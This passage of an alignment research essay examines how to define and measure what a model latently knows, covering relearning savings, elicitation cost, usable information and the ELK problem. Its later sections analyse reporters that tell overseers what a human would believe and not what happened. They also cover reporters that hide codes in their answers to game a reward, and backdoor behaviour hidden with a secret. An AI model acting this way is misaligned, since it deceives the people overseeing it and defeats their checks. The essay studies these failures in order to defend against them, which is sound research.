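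$$\nu L = f\,\nu L+\nu L_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{L-L_t}{L}=f$$

The result doesn't depend on the length of the list or on how well the learner has to know it. The assumption fits data from another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he read lists up to 64 times and measured how long he needed to finish learning them a day later. A straight line calculated from his 24-hour saving explains 99.75% of the variance in those times.

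Neural networks probably don't meet the assumption. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of having learned a fact before was greatest after about two updates and had nearly disappeared by the sixteenth. The saving therefore depends on the standard the model has to reach, and a saving of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the fact remains.

### Choosing the control

Ebbinghaus could compare the work of relearning material with the work of learning it the first time. Researchers rarely have a record of how much work a language model needed to learn one fact among trillions of tokens, so the control has to be another model or another fact. Ideally, the control differs from the case under test only in that the model hasn't learned the fact in question. This rules out a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything else either.

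Zhou came close to the ideal by varying what Qwen was first trained on for each invented fact. In one run, the training text stated that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In another, it mentioned Myrorak and zoridium in separate sentences that never linked them, and in a third, it stated that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Zhou then trained the model on other facts until it had partly forgotten this material, and taught it the correct answer.

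Compared with the run that kept the words apart, reading the fact beforehand saved about 0.69 updates, or 18% of the roughly four needed for a completely new fact. Reading the wrong element beforehand saved nothing, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. Measured against the wrong-element run, the saving is 24%, but Zhou treats this as an upper bound because the wrong answer may interfere with learning the right one. These figures are averages over 192 facts. For a single fact, a difference of less than one update would be very hard to tell from noise.

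The control matters for skills too. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. A model that went from German to French lost almost all its ability to recognise German. It then relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than one that had learned English before French. The English-first model therefore needed only about 1.7% fewer steps than the French-only one, so little of the saving came from having learned just any other language first.

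Plantinga and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between the models. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds, reduced the advantage most. The model had probably kept a better way of processing German sounds, but little German vocabulary. A model can have an advantage in learning a whole skill because it kept one part of that skill, as may have happened in Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment on Korean.

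When no suitable control model exists, a researcher can compare how much training it takes to teach the true answer to one copy of the model and a false answer to another. Zhou mentions that psychologists have similarly compared original and alternative associations. To test for knowledge of Pfeiffer's son, a researcher would train some copies of GPT-4 to answer "Tom Cruise" and others to name equally famous actors. If "Tom Cruise" consistently took less training, the model would seem to hold some trace of the fact in this direction. Nobody appears to have run this test, so the table lists the case as unclear.

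Any of these comparisons needs a measure of noise. Zhou had planned to wait until the answers from runs with and without the fact were within 0.03 of each other on a standard measure of distance between probabilities. But models with the same history and different random seeds were already 0.040 apart. A threshold for the saving must likewise exceed the differences between controls.

### The shape of the learning curve

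Donoway and colleagues look at the trend in excess description length (EDL) per example, which requires no control model. EDL per example falls throughout when training elicits an ability, but may rise first when training teaches one. When they randomly shuffled the training labels as a check, EDL fell to nearly zero, so the measure seems to depend on there being something to learn.

Translation suits this rule because it has many parts. The curve could rise for a model that still had to learn thousands of French words, but it should fall from the start for a model that had already learned them.

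The rule fails for isolated facts, which a model can learn from a single example. If Myrorak's element has eight equally likely answers, the first label takes 3 bits and rewordings of the question need no more, so EDL per example falls from 3 bits after one example to 1.5 after two and 0.75 after four. The fact would count as elicited even though the model learned it during the training. For the capital of France, the model needs almost no bits at any point, so there is no curve to interpret and the experimenter has to rely on asking the plain question.

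Even for skills, a falling curve is weaker evidence of elicitation than a rising curve is of teaching. Donoway and colleagues note that a model may learn the answer format first, which makes the curve fall before it rises. An experimenter who stopped too early would see only the fall and conclude that the model already had the skill.

### What a stated actor could afford

For some purposes, who could make a model use an ability matters more than where the ability came from. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while teaching a model a new one takes more information. The threshold could then depend on the resources of a specified actor, as when developers fix a fine-tuning budget for safety tests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* addresses a related question, whether evaluators have tried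 hard enough to bound what people could get from a model, by comparing the two groups' labour and skills.

The description of the actor has to include what the actor already knows. Someone who has read that Myrorak's element is zoridium can teach it to a model with very little computation. Someone who doesn't know the element can't write the sentence to train on, and no amount of computation will extract the answer from a model that lacks it, so the rule correctly counts the fact as unknown for this person. By contrast, an actor with a list of candidates could find Pfeiffer's son by asking GPT-4 about each candidate's mother, even without access to the weights.

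An actor with enough money can teach a model almost any skill. The rule would then count a model as able to translate into French even if the actor had to teach it all its French, and the same weights would "know" more whenever computation became cheaper. This is acceptable for judging what someone could do with the model, but it poorly describes what the model has learned.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest separating the model's contribution from the actor's by applying their definition of the information a model contains to dangerous tasks. If the model contains little information about such a task, releasing its weights does not make the task easier. This information is a saving relative to having no model at all, and nobody can compute it exactly.

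### Costs without a natural break

Any numerical threshold is open to the objection that two models can have nearly the same elicitation cost, yet only the one below the threshold counts as knowing the fact. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a single combination of program length and performance, so they report a whole curve.

Ebbinghaus's results also form a curve. With $t$ as the time in minutes, counted from one minute before learning ended, he fitted the saving in per cent with

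$$Q=\frac{100\,k}{(\log_{10}t)^{c}+k},\qquad k=1.84,\quad c=1.25$$

This gives 30% after a day, 21% after a month, and 17% after a year, though a year is far beyond his data. The syllables don't go from known to forgotten at any particular point, and Ebbinghaus expected the effect of the first learning to take an indefinitely long time to disappear. The curve can describe his memory completely without such a point. Knowledge in a model could similarly be graded by stating how well the model does at each level of elicitation effort.

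The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't always make a threshold arbitrary. If teaching a skill takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one, as *Bits That Count* reports, every threshold between the two ranges gives the same results. For isolated facts there may be no such gap. In Zhou's experiment, a partly forgotten fact saved less than one update compared with its control, so many classifications would depend on exactly where the threshold was set.

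A developer must decide whether to release a model, so it has to choose a point on the curve. The resources available to the relevant people are a better basis for that choice than the curve's shape.

### When units disagree

A second objection is that which of two abilities costs more to elicit can depend on the unit. Suppose an experimenter can elicit one ability with a single example, but finds the right example only after trying 1,000, each in its own training run. Any 100 examples will elicit a second ability in one run. The first ability takes a hundredth as many examples as the second, but 1,000 times as many training runs.

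The same can happen with trained parameters, since one ability might need 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, and another the reverse.

If one ability takes less to elicit than another in every unit, the choice of unit doesn't matter. Otherwise, it depends on the purpose. To tell whether a fact came from the model or the procedure, we should measure the information the procedure supplied, including any gained by choosing among attempts. Keeping the best of 1,000 examples adds only about 10 bits, so a long search can still reveal an ability rather than teach it. But if we want to know whether someone could elicit the ability in practice, we should count the time and money spent on all 1,000 attempts.

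### Dependence on the training algorithm

Even in a single unit, the cost depends on how the experimenter trains the model. Donoway and colleagues state in a formal proposition that two training algorithms generally give different values of EDL, even with the same data and starting weights. They consider this a feature because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information from data.

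That is a good reply if EDL is meant to measure a training run. It is less convincing if EDL is meant to measure what the model knew before training, since the starting weights are the same whichever algorithm the experimenter picks. The general form takes the lowest cost over a class of procedures, so it does not need to name an algorithm. But researchers know only the lowest cost among the procedures they have tried, so a better optimizer could change a fact's classification from unknown to known without any change to the model.

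The type of training also cannot settle whether it revealed an ability or taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. If reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts, has to keep the model close to its original form, it may only make existing behaviour more likely.

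Using the same algorithm on the model and the control makes the saving depend less on the algorithm. Suppose the control needs 4 updates and the model needs 3.2, a saving of 20%. An optimizer that halves both numbers leaves the saving at 20%, but one that removes a single update from each raises it to 27%. Zhou therefore reports the 18% saving as a result for one fixed training recipe, not as a constant of the model or its facts.

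## Information that is present but expensive to compute

A better optimizer may make a fact easier to elicit, but no known procedure can extract some information, even though all of it is present. Demski's example is a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone with a readable copy who wants to speed up a program can look the algorithm up and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to write SuperSort. If their only copy is encrypted and they don't have the key, they have to try another approach. A language model could be in this position if it had memorised an encrypted file from its training data.

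### What the ciphertext determines

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how much an eavesdropper with unlimited time could work out from an encrypted message. In a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, or about $2^{88}$. If the eavesdropper has only 15 letters of the encrypted text (the ciphertext), many of these keys turn it into plausible English. With more letters the candidates drop out, and for ordinary ciphers a single solution remains after roughly

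$$N\approx\frac{H(K)}{D}$$

letters. Here $H(K)$ is the uncertainty about the key and $D$ is the redundancy of the language, which is about 3.2 bits per letter for English. The substitution cipher therefore has a unique solution after about 28 letters, and a cipher with a 128-bit key after about 40. A whole book is thousands of times longer than that. Its ciphertext leaves only one possible key and one possible text, so in Shannon's sense it contains as much information about SuperSort as the readable copy does.

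The exception is a cipher whose key is random and as long as the book. Every text of the right length is then a possible solution, and the ciphertext contains no information about which one is correct. A model that had memorised this ciphertext would have no knowledge of SuperSort under any definition.

If an encrypted book has a short key, only the work of finding the key protects the contents. Shannon treated this protection separately, as practical secrecy, because two ciphers can have unique solutions after the same number of letters of ciphertext and still differ greatly in the work needed to find them. A cost-based definition of latent knowledge is meant to count this work and so exclude the encrypted book.

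### The book under L-knowledge

L-knowledge requires a program whose length $K$ and running time $T$ satisfy $K+\log T<L$. Suppose that a program of 5,000 bits can decrypt the book and answer a question about it in $2^{30}$ steps if someone supplies the 128-bit key. Without that help, the program can either contain the key or try every key until one produces readable English:

| Program | $K$ | $\log_2 T$ | Sum |
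|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies the key | 5,000 | 30 | 5,030 |
| The key is part of the program | 5,128 | 30 | 5,158 |
| The program tries every key | slightly over 5,000 | up to 158 | about 5,158 |

Trying all $2^{128}$ keys at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years. But the search adds only 128 to the sum, because the definition uses the logarithm of the time. Writing the key into the program adds the same amount.

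A realistic reporter would require a far larger $L$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program for school mathematics was 4,358 bits long, and a translator for everything a predictor represents about a vault would presumably be longer. If the translator were 20,000 bits long and ran for $2^{40}$ steps, $L$ would have to exceed 20,040. At that limit, the predictor would also have L-knowledge of the encrypted book unless the key were about 15,000 bits long.

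The sum $K+\log T$ is a standard measure called Levin complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) equates it with the logarithm of the time a blind search through all programs takes, excluding the time spent checking answers. A limit of 20,040 on this sum therefore allows $2^{20{,}040}$ steps of search, which is enough to break any cipher in use.

Limiting $T$ separately, say to $2^{60}$ steps, would exclude the program that tries every key, but not the one that contains the key. Using a new key in each situation doesn't exclude that program either, because it can contain the key for one situation and opt out of the rest. To exclude the book, the definition has to fix the program before anyone draws the key. A program that contains a key would then work for only one of the $2^{128}$ possible keys.

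### Existing and being findable

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a fixed number of bits. There are more texts than outputs, so two different texts must share an output. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such a pair, called a collision. But Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program that prints a collision always exists. For a hash function with 160-bit outputs, there is a colliding pair of texts no longer than 160 bits each, so the program needs only about 320 bits and some fixed code. Still, perhaps nobody can write it, because nobody knows which texts to put in it.

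Security therefore can't mean that no efficient program finds collisions. Rogaway's solution is to state theorems as explicit constructions that turn any given attack on a signature scheme into a program that finds collisions. Anyone who could break the scheme could then find a collision. A theorem saying only that a collision-finding program exists if an attack exists would be trivially true.

Demski's conjecture that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge could also take this form. At present it is only a claim that a suitable program exists. The owners of the SmartVault would benefit more from a method that produces the program from the planner, since the conjecture could be true even if every method of finding the program were too slow to use.

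Length is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to find. A reporter may be thousands of bits longer than a cipher key and still be easier to find, because training can improve it gradually, with each useful change lowering its loss. Gradual improvement doesn't work on a good cipher, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same kind of gibberish as a random one. The right key is easier to recognise, though, because it produces readable English, whereas the SmartVault's owners can't check a reporter's answers in the cases that worry them.

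Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the theory of such problems in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. One standard problem is to decide whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints a given string within $t$ steps. Learning requires finding the program, which a correct "yes" doesn't reveal. They also note that learning arbitrary circuits of moderate size is intractable under cryptographic conjectures, although narrower tasks may be feasible. If those conjectures hold, no efficient training method can find every cheap reporter from labelled examples.

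### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules that an observer can use, which they call a predictive family. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$ be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any rule in $\mathcal V$ achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ be the lowest without seeing $X$. The usable information is the difference:

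$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Usable information is never negative because $\mathcal V$ must include rules that ignore $X$.

A small version of the SmartVault shows how processing can increase usable information. Let $a$ be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be 1 if the screen shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and the screen is misleading ($Y=1$) when $a$ and $b$ differ. Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, which turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. The best probe on $a$ and $b$ outputs a probability of one half for every input. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the inputs, so the usable information is zero even though $a$ and $b$ together determine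 $Y$.

Now suppose that the next layer of the network also computes the product $ab$. Then

$$Y=a+b-2ab,$$

which is a weighted sum of the three numbers. A linear probe can now predict $Y$ as accurately as anyone likes, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Under Shannon's definition it was 1 bit all along, as in Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about BERT. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information of which linear predictors can use little.

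Decryption is a larger example of the same effect. Xu and colleagues consider messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and take $\mathcal V$ to be a class of rules for processing ordinary language. The ciphertext then contains almost no usable information about what the messages discuss, and decryption creates that usable information. The measure also depends on direction. Some functions appear to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so their inputs contain far more usable information about their outputs than the outputs do about the inputs.

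This definition excludes the encrypted book only if no rule in $\mathcal V$ can decrypt it. The loss in the formula is the lowest that any rule in the family achieves, whether or not anyone can identify that rule. Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains all programs of up to 6,000 bits that run for up to $2^{40}$ steps, and every message uses the same key. Then one of those programs contains the key, and the whole book counts as usable. If $\mathcal V$ contains only language-processing rules, the book is still excluded because those rules can't decrypt anything.

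A researcher estimates usable information by training a predictor. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of predictors is simple enough, the best estimate from a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows. This part of their theory is more useful for latent knowledge than the definition alone, because a researcher who has measured usable information on new data also has a predictor that can use it.

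### Information for observers with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what an observer with limited time can learn from what will look random to that observer. Let $X$ be a random dataset and $\mathcal P_T$ the set of programs that compute the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within time $T$. They choose the program that gives the shortest total description:

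$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\;\big\{|P|+\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The other term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks unpredictable to the observer.

Pseudorandom generators are one example. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits. But the output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits for an efficient observer without the seed, and almost no epiplexity. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer. An encrypted book would look much the same to a reader without the key, and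 that reader would learn nothing from it.

Finzi and colleagues point out that Levin complexity gives a different result: it stays near the length of the seed, because a short, fast program containing the seed prints the whole output. L-knowledge includes the encrypted book for the same reason. Epiplexity avoids the problem by fixing the program before averaging over all the seeds that might have produced the data.

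Experiments with cellular automata show that how well a model learns to predict an outcome can depend heavily on the computation required. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell at each step based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which is periodic, and kept improving on rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, which is chaotic.

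Yet a short, fast program can apply rule 30 to the row with only $48\times64=3{,}072$ cell updates, and the model did not learn it in training. The model may have been unable to represent that program, since a network has a limited number of layers to carry out 48 successive steps. On an easier version with eight steps, a model did learn to predict the final row from the initial one almost perfectly, but not the initial row from the final one. Whether a trained reporter could learn how a row of dominoes will fall would likewise depend on how complicated the fall is.

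Finzi and colleagues often estimate epiplexity from the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, which is nearly the same quantity as excess description length (EDL). They call this a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that anyone could reconstruct the model within the time limit. A stricter method, in which one model learns from samples generated by another, usually gave values several times smaller. The two methods mostly ranked datasets alike, so EDL may be more reliable for comparing training runs than as an absolute number of bits.

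### The same weights for different observers

If a model has memorised the encrypted book, whether it knows the contents seems to depend on who is asking. The argument has four premises:

1. A model knows a fact if someone can make it report the fact at a cost below the threshold.
2. The cost includes what the person has to find out or compute, but not what they already have.
3. The person who encrypted the book has the key, and nobody else does.
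4. Decrypting the book with the key costs less than the threshold, and every way of doing so without the key costs more.

The same weights therefore count as knowing how SuperSort works only for the key-holder. The general form of the cost needs another argument, $C_E(M,F,q\mid h)$, where $h$ is what the person already has.

Information can also be present but hard to compute in ordinary arithmetic. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson discusses Robert Stalnaker's example that many people can easily confirm that $43\times37=1591$ but can't easily name the prime factors of 1591. Someone who knows that 37 is one factor can find the other with one division.

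The second premise is the easiest to dispute. We could make the elicitation cost the same for everyone by counting the key's length even for the person who has it. But that would add only 128 bits, and the book qualified as L-knowledge because the key is that short. It would also be hard to justify counting the key for someone who has it but not counting English or the decryption algorithm, which a reader of the book also needs.

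The model doesn't learn the contents from the key, either, because the key is far too short to contain a book. Applying it to a model that had not memorised the ciphertext would produce nonsense. If the key could be as long as the book, though, for any string of the right length there would be a key that turns it into an explanation of SuperSort. Someone who chose that key after seeing the string would be supplying the whole text.

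Aaronson uses a similar test against the claim that a waterfall plays chess because its states could be labelled to match good moves. Getting a move from the waterfall would require a program that efficiently encodes the position and reads off the answer. Aaronson conjectures that any such program could play equally well, in similar time, without the waterfall. The same test can be applied to a model by running the elicitation procedure without it. The key-holder then gets nothing, so the contents must have come from the model.

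### Which observer to use

One response is to accept that knowledge is relative to an observer. Finzi and colleagues treat information this way, as depending on the observer's computational resources and on whether the observer has the key. This suits questions about misuse, where it matters who could extract what from a model. But it also means that a model could start to know the book because someone leaked the key, even though its weights hadn't changed. An overseer could also correctly conclude that, relative to the overseer, the model doesn't know a fact, without learning whether other people could extract it.

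Another response is to fix a standard observer and define "knows" relative to that observer unless someone specifies another. Cryptography offers a reasonable convention, in which Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key. He defended this assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe. A standard observer for models might likewise know the architecture, the weights and all published methods, but no randomly chosen secrets. It would also need a fixed budget of examples and computation.

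The budget has to be a specific number. Requiring the observer to run in polynomial time excludes nothing when the size of the problem is fixed, because any constant number of steps is technically polynomial. Aaronson's example is perfect play on an ordinary chessboard, which would take roughly $10^{60}$ steps. Trying all 128-bit keys also takes a constant number of steps. The standard observer should also be too weak to work out the fact without the model, since otherwise its success would not be evidence about the model. A new method could change what the standard observer can elicit, and the standard would then have to change too. A standard observer with a fixed budget seems the most practical option for comparing models, because two laboratories could apply it and get the same answer.

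The remaining option is to judge knowledge by what the model itself can access. A model that has memorised the ciphertext but can't decrypt it doesn't know how SuperSort works, even if someone else has the key. If the model also stores the key and uses it to write faster programs, it does know. This test agrees with Demski's original judgement about the book's two owners and with ARC's criterion that a model must use what it knows. It also explains what is wrong when a model relies on SuperSort but denies knowing it.

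But a model might keep a fact in a form that its later layers can use and that no practical probe can read. Christiano hopes that when a predictor uses a fact to lower its loss, a reporter for that fact need not be much more complex than the predictor, apart from the part that describes how people think. That would limit the reporter's length, but someone would still have to find it. Someone who builds a network can also hide behaviour in it that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly find without a secret. If the weights don't contain the secret either, the model can't produce the behaviour until someone supplies the secret. If we judged the model by its own access, it would then lack an ability that the holder of the secret could elicit with almost no effort.

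## Why low cost does not single out the honest reporter

A reporter that takes few resources to train may correctly answer every question that people can check without reporting what the model knows. In the SmartVault example of Christiano and colleagues, the direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what is happening, but disagree when the camera footage is misleading.

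### Two reporters that fit the same answers

A direct translator restates the predictor's model of the world in human concepts. People might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond, finds which human category its location fits, and answers accordingly.

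A human simulator takes only the video so far, the planned actions and the predicted video, and reasons as a person would after seeing them. If the plan ends with the diamond gone and the camera rigged, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI operating the vault, so that human judges can follow everything it does and label the answers confidently. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over. But if all the labels are correct, what a person would conclude from the video always matches what happened. The honest reporter and the reporter that gives the person's conclusion then both fit the data perfectly, so the training loss can't be used to choose between them.

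Mistaken labels favour the simulator, because it predicts the judges' mistakes and the translator does not. Suppose the translator takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe, and assigns a probability of one in a thousand to any answer that contradicts its own. Encoding a mistaken label then takes about 10 bits with the translator and almost none with the simulator, so a hundred mistakes cancel the translator's advantage. This applies only to systematic mistakes, since the simulator can't predict random slips either. Christiano and colleagues think that judges could perhaps label a billion examples without an error, but that taking such care over every example would cost too much. They suggest finding the few examples that most influence the reporter and checking or discarding those.

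### When the simulator becomes cheaper

If the data can't separate the two reporters, perhaps cost can. The translator seems as if it should be cheaper, since it only looks up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. The argument against this has four steps:

1. The simulator needs the human model of the world, a way to reason with it, and a way to read the video from the predictor. The cost of these stays roughly the same as the predictor grows.
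2. The translator needs to know how the predictor represents each human concept, and the cost of this can grow with the predictor.
3. If it keeps growing, it eventually exceeds the simulator's cost.
4. From then on, a search for the cheapest reporter that fits the labels will find the simulator.

In a toy version, the predictor has $N$ variables, the simulator costs a fixed $S$ bits, and the translator costs $aN$ bits. The costs are equal at

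$$N^*=\frac{S}{a}$$

With $S$ at 10 million bits and $a$ at 0.01 bits per variable, the crossing point is a billion variables. The translator takes 1 million bits at 100 million variables, a tenth as many as the simulator, and 100 million bits at 10 billion variables, ten times as many as the simulator.

Training a separate reporter for each question delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it. The translator then has to express only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model to answer even one question well. This might reduce $a$ by a factor of a thousand and move the crossing to a trillion variables.

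The second step is the most doubtful, because a very large predictor might still represent the diamond simply. Christiano and colleagues argue only that nobody can rule out the growth, which is enough because they want a method that works in the worst case. They imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room, using a predictor that models the room as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each new layer could make the translation longer. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

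The simulator may also need fewer bits than the toy case assumes. A predictor that has learned to forecast human behaviour already contains a model of how people judge, and a reporter that shares its computation could reuse that model. If this reduced $S$ to 1 million bits, the crossing would come at 100 million variables.

### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison more precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Their predictor models the individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts by positing objects. For example, one kind has size 5 and moves diagonally, and another has size 13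 and moves along a row or column at twice the speed.

When someone asks whether an object will be in a certain place, the translator searches the predictor's possible grids for the object's exact cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of the grids that contain it. The simulator computes the counts people would see and the objects they would infer from those counts.

The translator therefore has to store the whole pattern for each object. A pattern of five cells takes few bits, but an irregular pattern of a million cells could take about a million. A person needs to know only how large the object is, how it moves and how it arises, and a size of up to a million takes just 20 bits. For large enough objects, the human model is shorter than the list of patterns.

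The simulator can also be faster than the honest reporter. Checking for a pattern means comparing every cell, so the time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people see larger objects in correspondingly less detail, so human inference time grows more slowly. Without that assumption, the simulator might be shorter but slower.

### Penalties meant to favour the translator

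Because of the crossing point, a simple penalty on the reporter's complexity does not work. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for other penalties that would apply to a simulator but not to a translator.

Computation time is one candidate. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to infer from the video what probably happened, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But if the training questions require only easy inference, the simulator's running time is fixed, while the translator's can grow with the predictor, because it may have to look at a great many of the predictor's perhaps $10^{13}$ variables. Making the questions harder helps only if the translator can answer them in less time than the simulator. Asking about the contents of an encrypted message would not help, for example, because neither reporter could decrypt it.

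They also considered penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The simulator depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, and the picture tears after the thief has gone. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the picture tears. The penalty fails when a thief rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal anything. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, a reporter can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes earlier than the translator, and it misses any theft that follows.

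Another penalty targets reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce nonsense with almost any other predictor. The simulator works with every predictor that represents the video in the same way. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the expected predictor, making one random check against it before each answer, and giving nonsense answers if the check fails. It then works with only one predictor and needs hardly any extra computation. The description may also be short, even for a predictor with a huge number of variables, as when the same physical laws apply to every atom.

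Comparing answers across many situations looks more promising. Suppose that repeatedly accessing a certain memory location helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, so when a plan includes the access, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond. A person who doesn't know what the access does assigns each a 1% chance. The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases, and the person then considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, with little chance that both occurred. The simulator's answers therefore imply tampering in about 25% of cases, a safe diamond in about 25%, and both in less than 1%, whereas both would occur in about 6% if the two were independent. The translator's answers don't show this negative correlation, so an overseer could penalise the simulator for it.

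A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to remove the correlation, but it would first have to find where human expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor for this would take a lot of computation. However, a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same mistakes, using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the predictor's size. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive.

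### Proposals from the prize competition

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the organisation invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, and the videos are identical, the translator gives different answers while the simulator gives the same one. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a seed for randomly picking one of the worlds a person would consider possible after watching the video. If a person would put the chance of theft at 10%, this reporter would report a theft for about a tenth of the predictor's possible states, whether or not those states represent one. It would cost hardly more than the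 ordinary simulator.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter can earn that reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the rules prevent that, it can put the code in its answers about things the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this last trick could defeat, because the trick requires a more pessimistic assumption.

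Another proposal starts with a small predictor, for which the translator should cost less than the simulator, and enlarges it step by step, penalizing the change in the reporter at each step instead of its total cost. In the toy case, the reporter would start as a translator well below the crossing point, and at every later step a small update to the translator would cost less than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center objects that the predictor may not grow smoothly. If it starts to predict in a new way, for example by tracking whole objects instead of cells, the reporter needs a new translation for that part, and adding a simulator there may cost less.

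### Replies to the argument

Christiano and colleagues found computation time more hopeful than complexity, because the simulator's running time need not stay fixed. Suppose harder training questions add $bN$ to the simulator's running time in the toy case, making it $S+bN$. If $b$ is at least as large as $a$, the translator is faster however large the predictor becomes. Someone would have to find questions that people can label correctly and that take much more work to answer from the video than from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such questions exist. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter contains a translator along with other shortcuts, because they hope another method could then extract the translator.

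In another reply, Christiano hopes that the translator need not be much more complex than the predictor, apart from a term for the human model. Training a predictor and an honest reporter together might then be little harder than training the predictor alone. This answers the worry that an honest reporter would be too hard to train. It does not make the translator the lowest-cost reporter, because a cost of $aN$ can be less than the predictor's size and still exceed $S$.

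### Whose knowledge a reporter expresses

If the translator costs less than the threshold $B$, the predictor counts as knowing about the theft, even if a simulator would cost less. But a researcher who has trained one small reporter and found it accurate can't tell from its cost and accuracy whether it is a translator or a simulator.

Training the reporter on a network with random weights wouldn't settle this either. A simulator needs a predicted video, which a random network can't supply, so both kinds of reporter would fail. A more useful control gives the reporter the observations without the internal state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies this control to language models that describe another model's activations in words. On some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original text.

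*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies a similar reporter, the activation oracle. An oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions in ordinary language about that model's activations. Because it is a copy, it has the original's general knowledge and could use it to guess the answers. It can also fail to name a concept that a researcher can decode from the activations.

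A model can also reach near-perfect accuracy on new examples by using a clue that happens to correlate with the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two language models to find the step at which another AI system's work went wrong. After fine-tuning, the models picked the labelled step in 310 or 311 of 311 held-out records. But an edit to the records that left the faulty step unchanged reduced their accuracy by 31 to 99 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the larger model lost only 4.5 points from the same edit, although it was right only about half the time.

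### The quirky models

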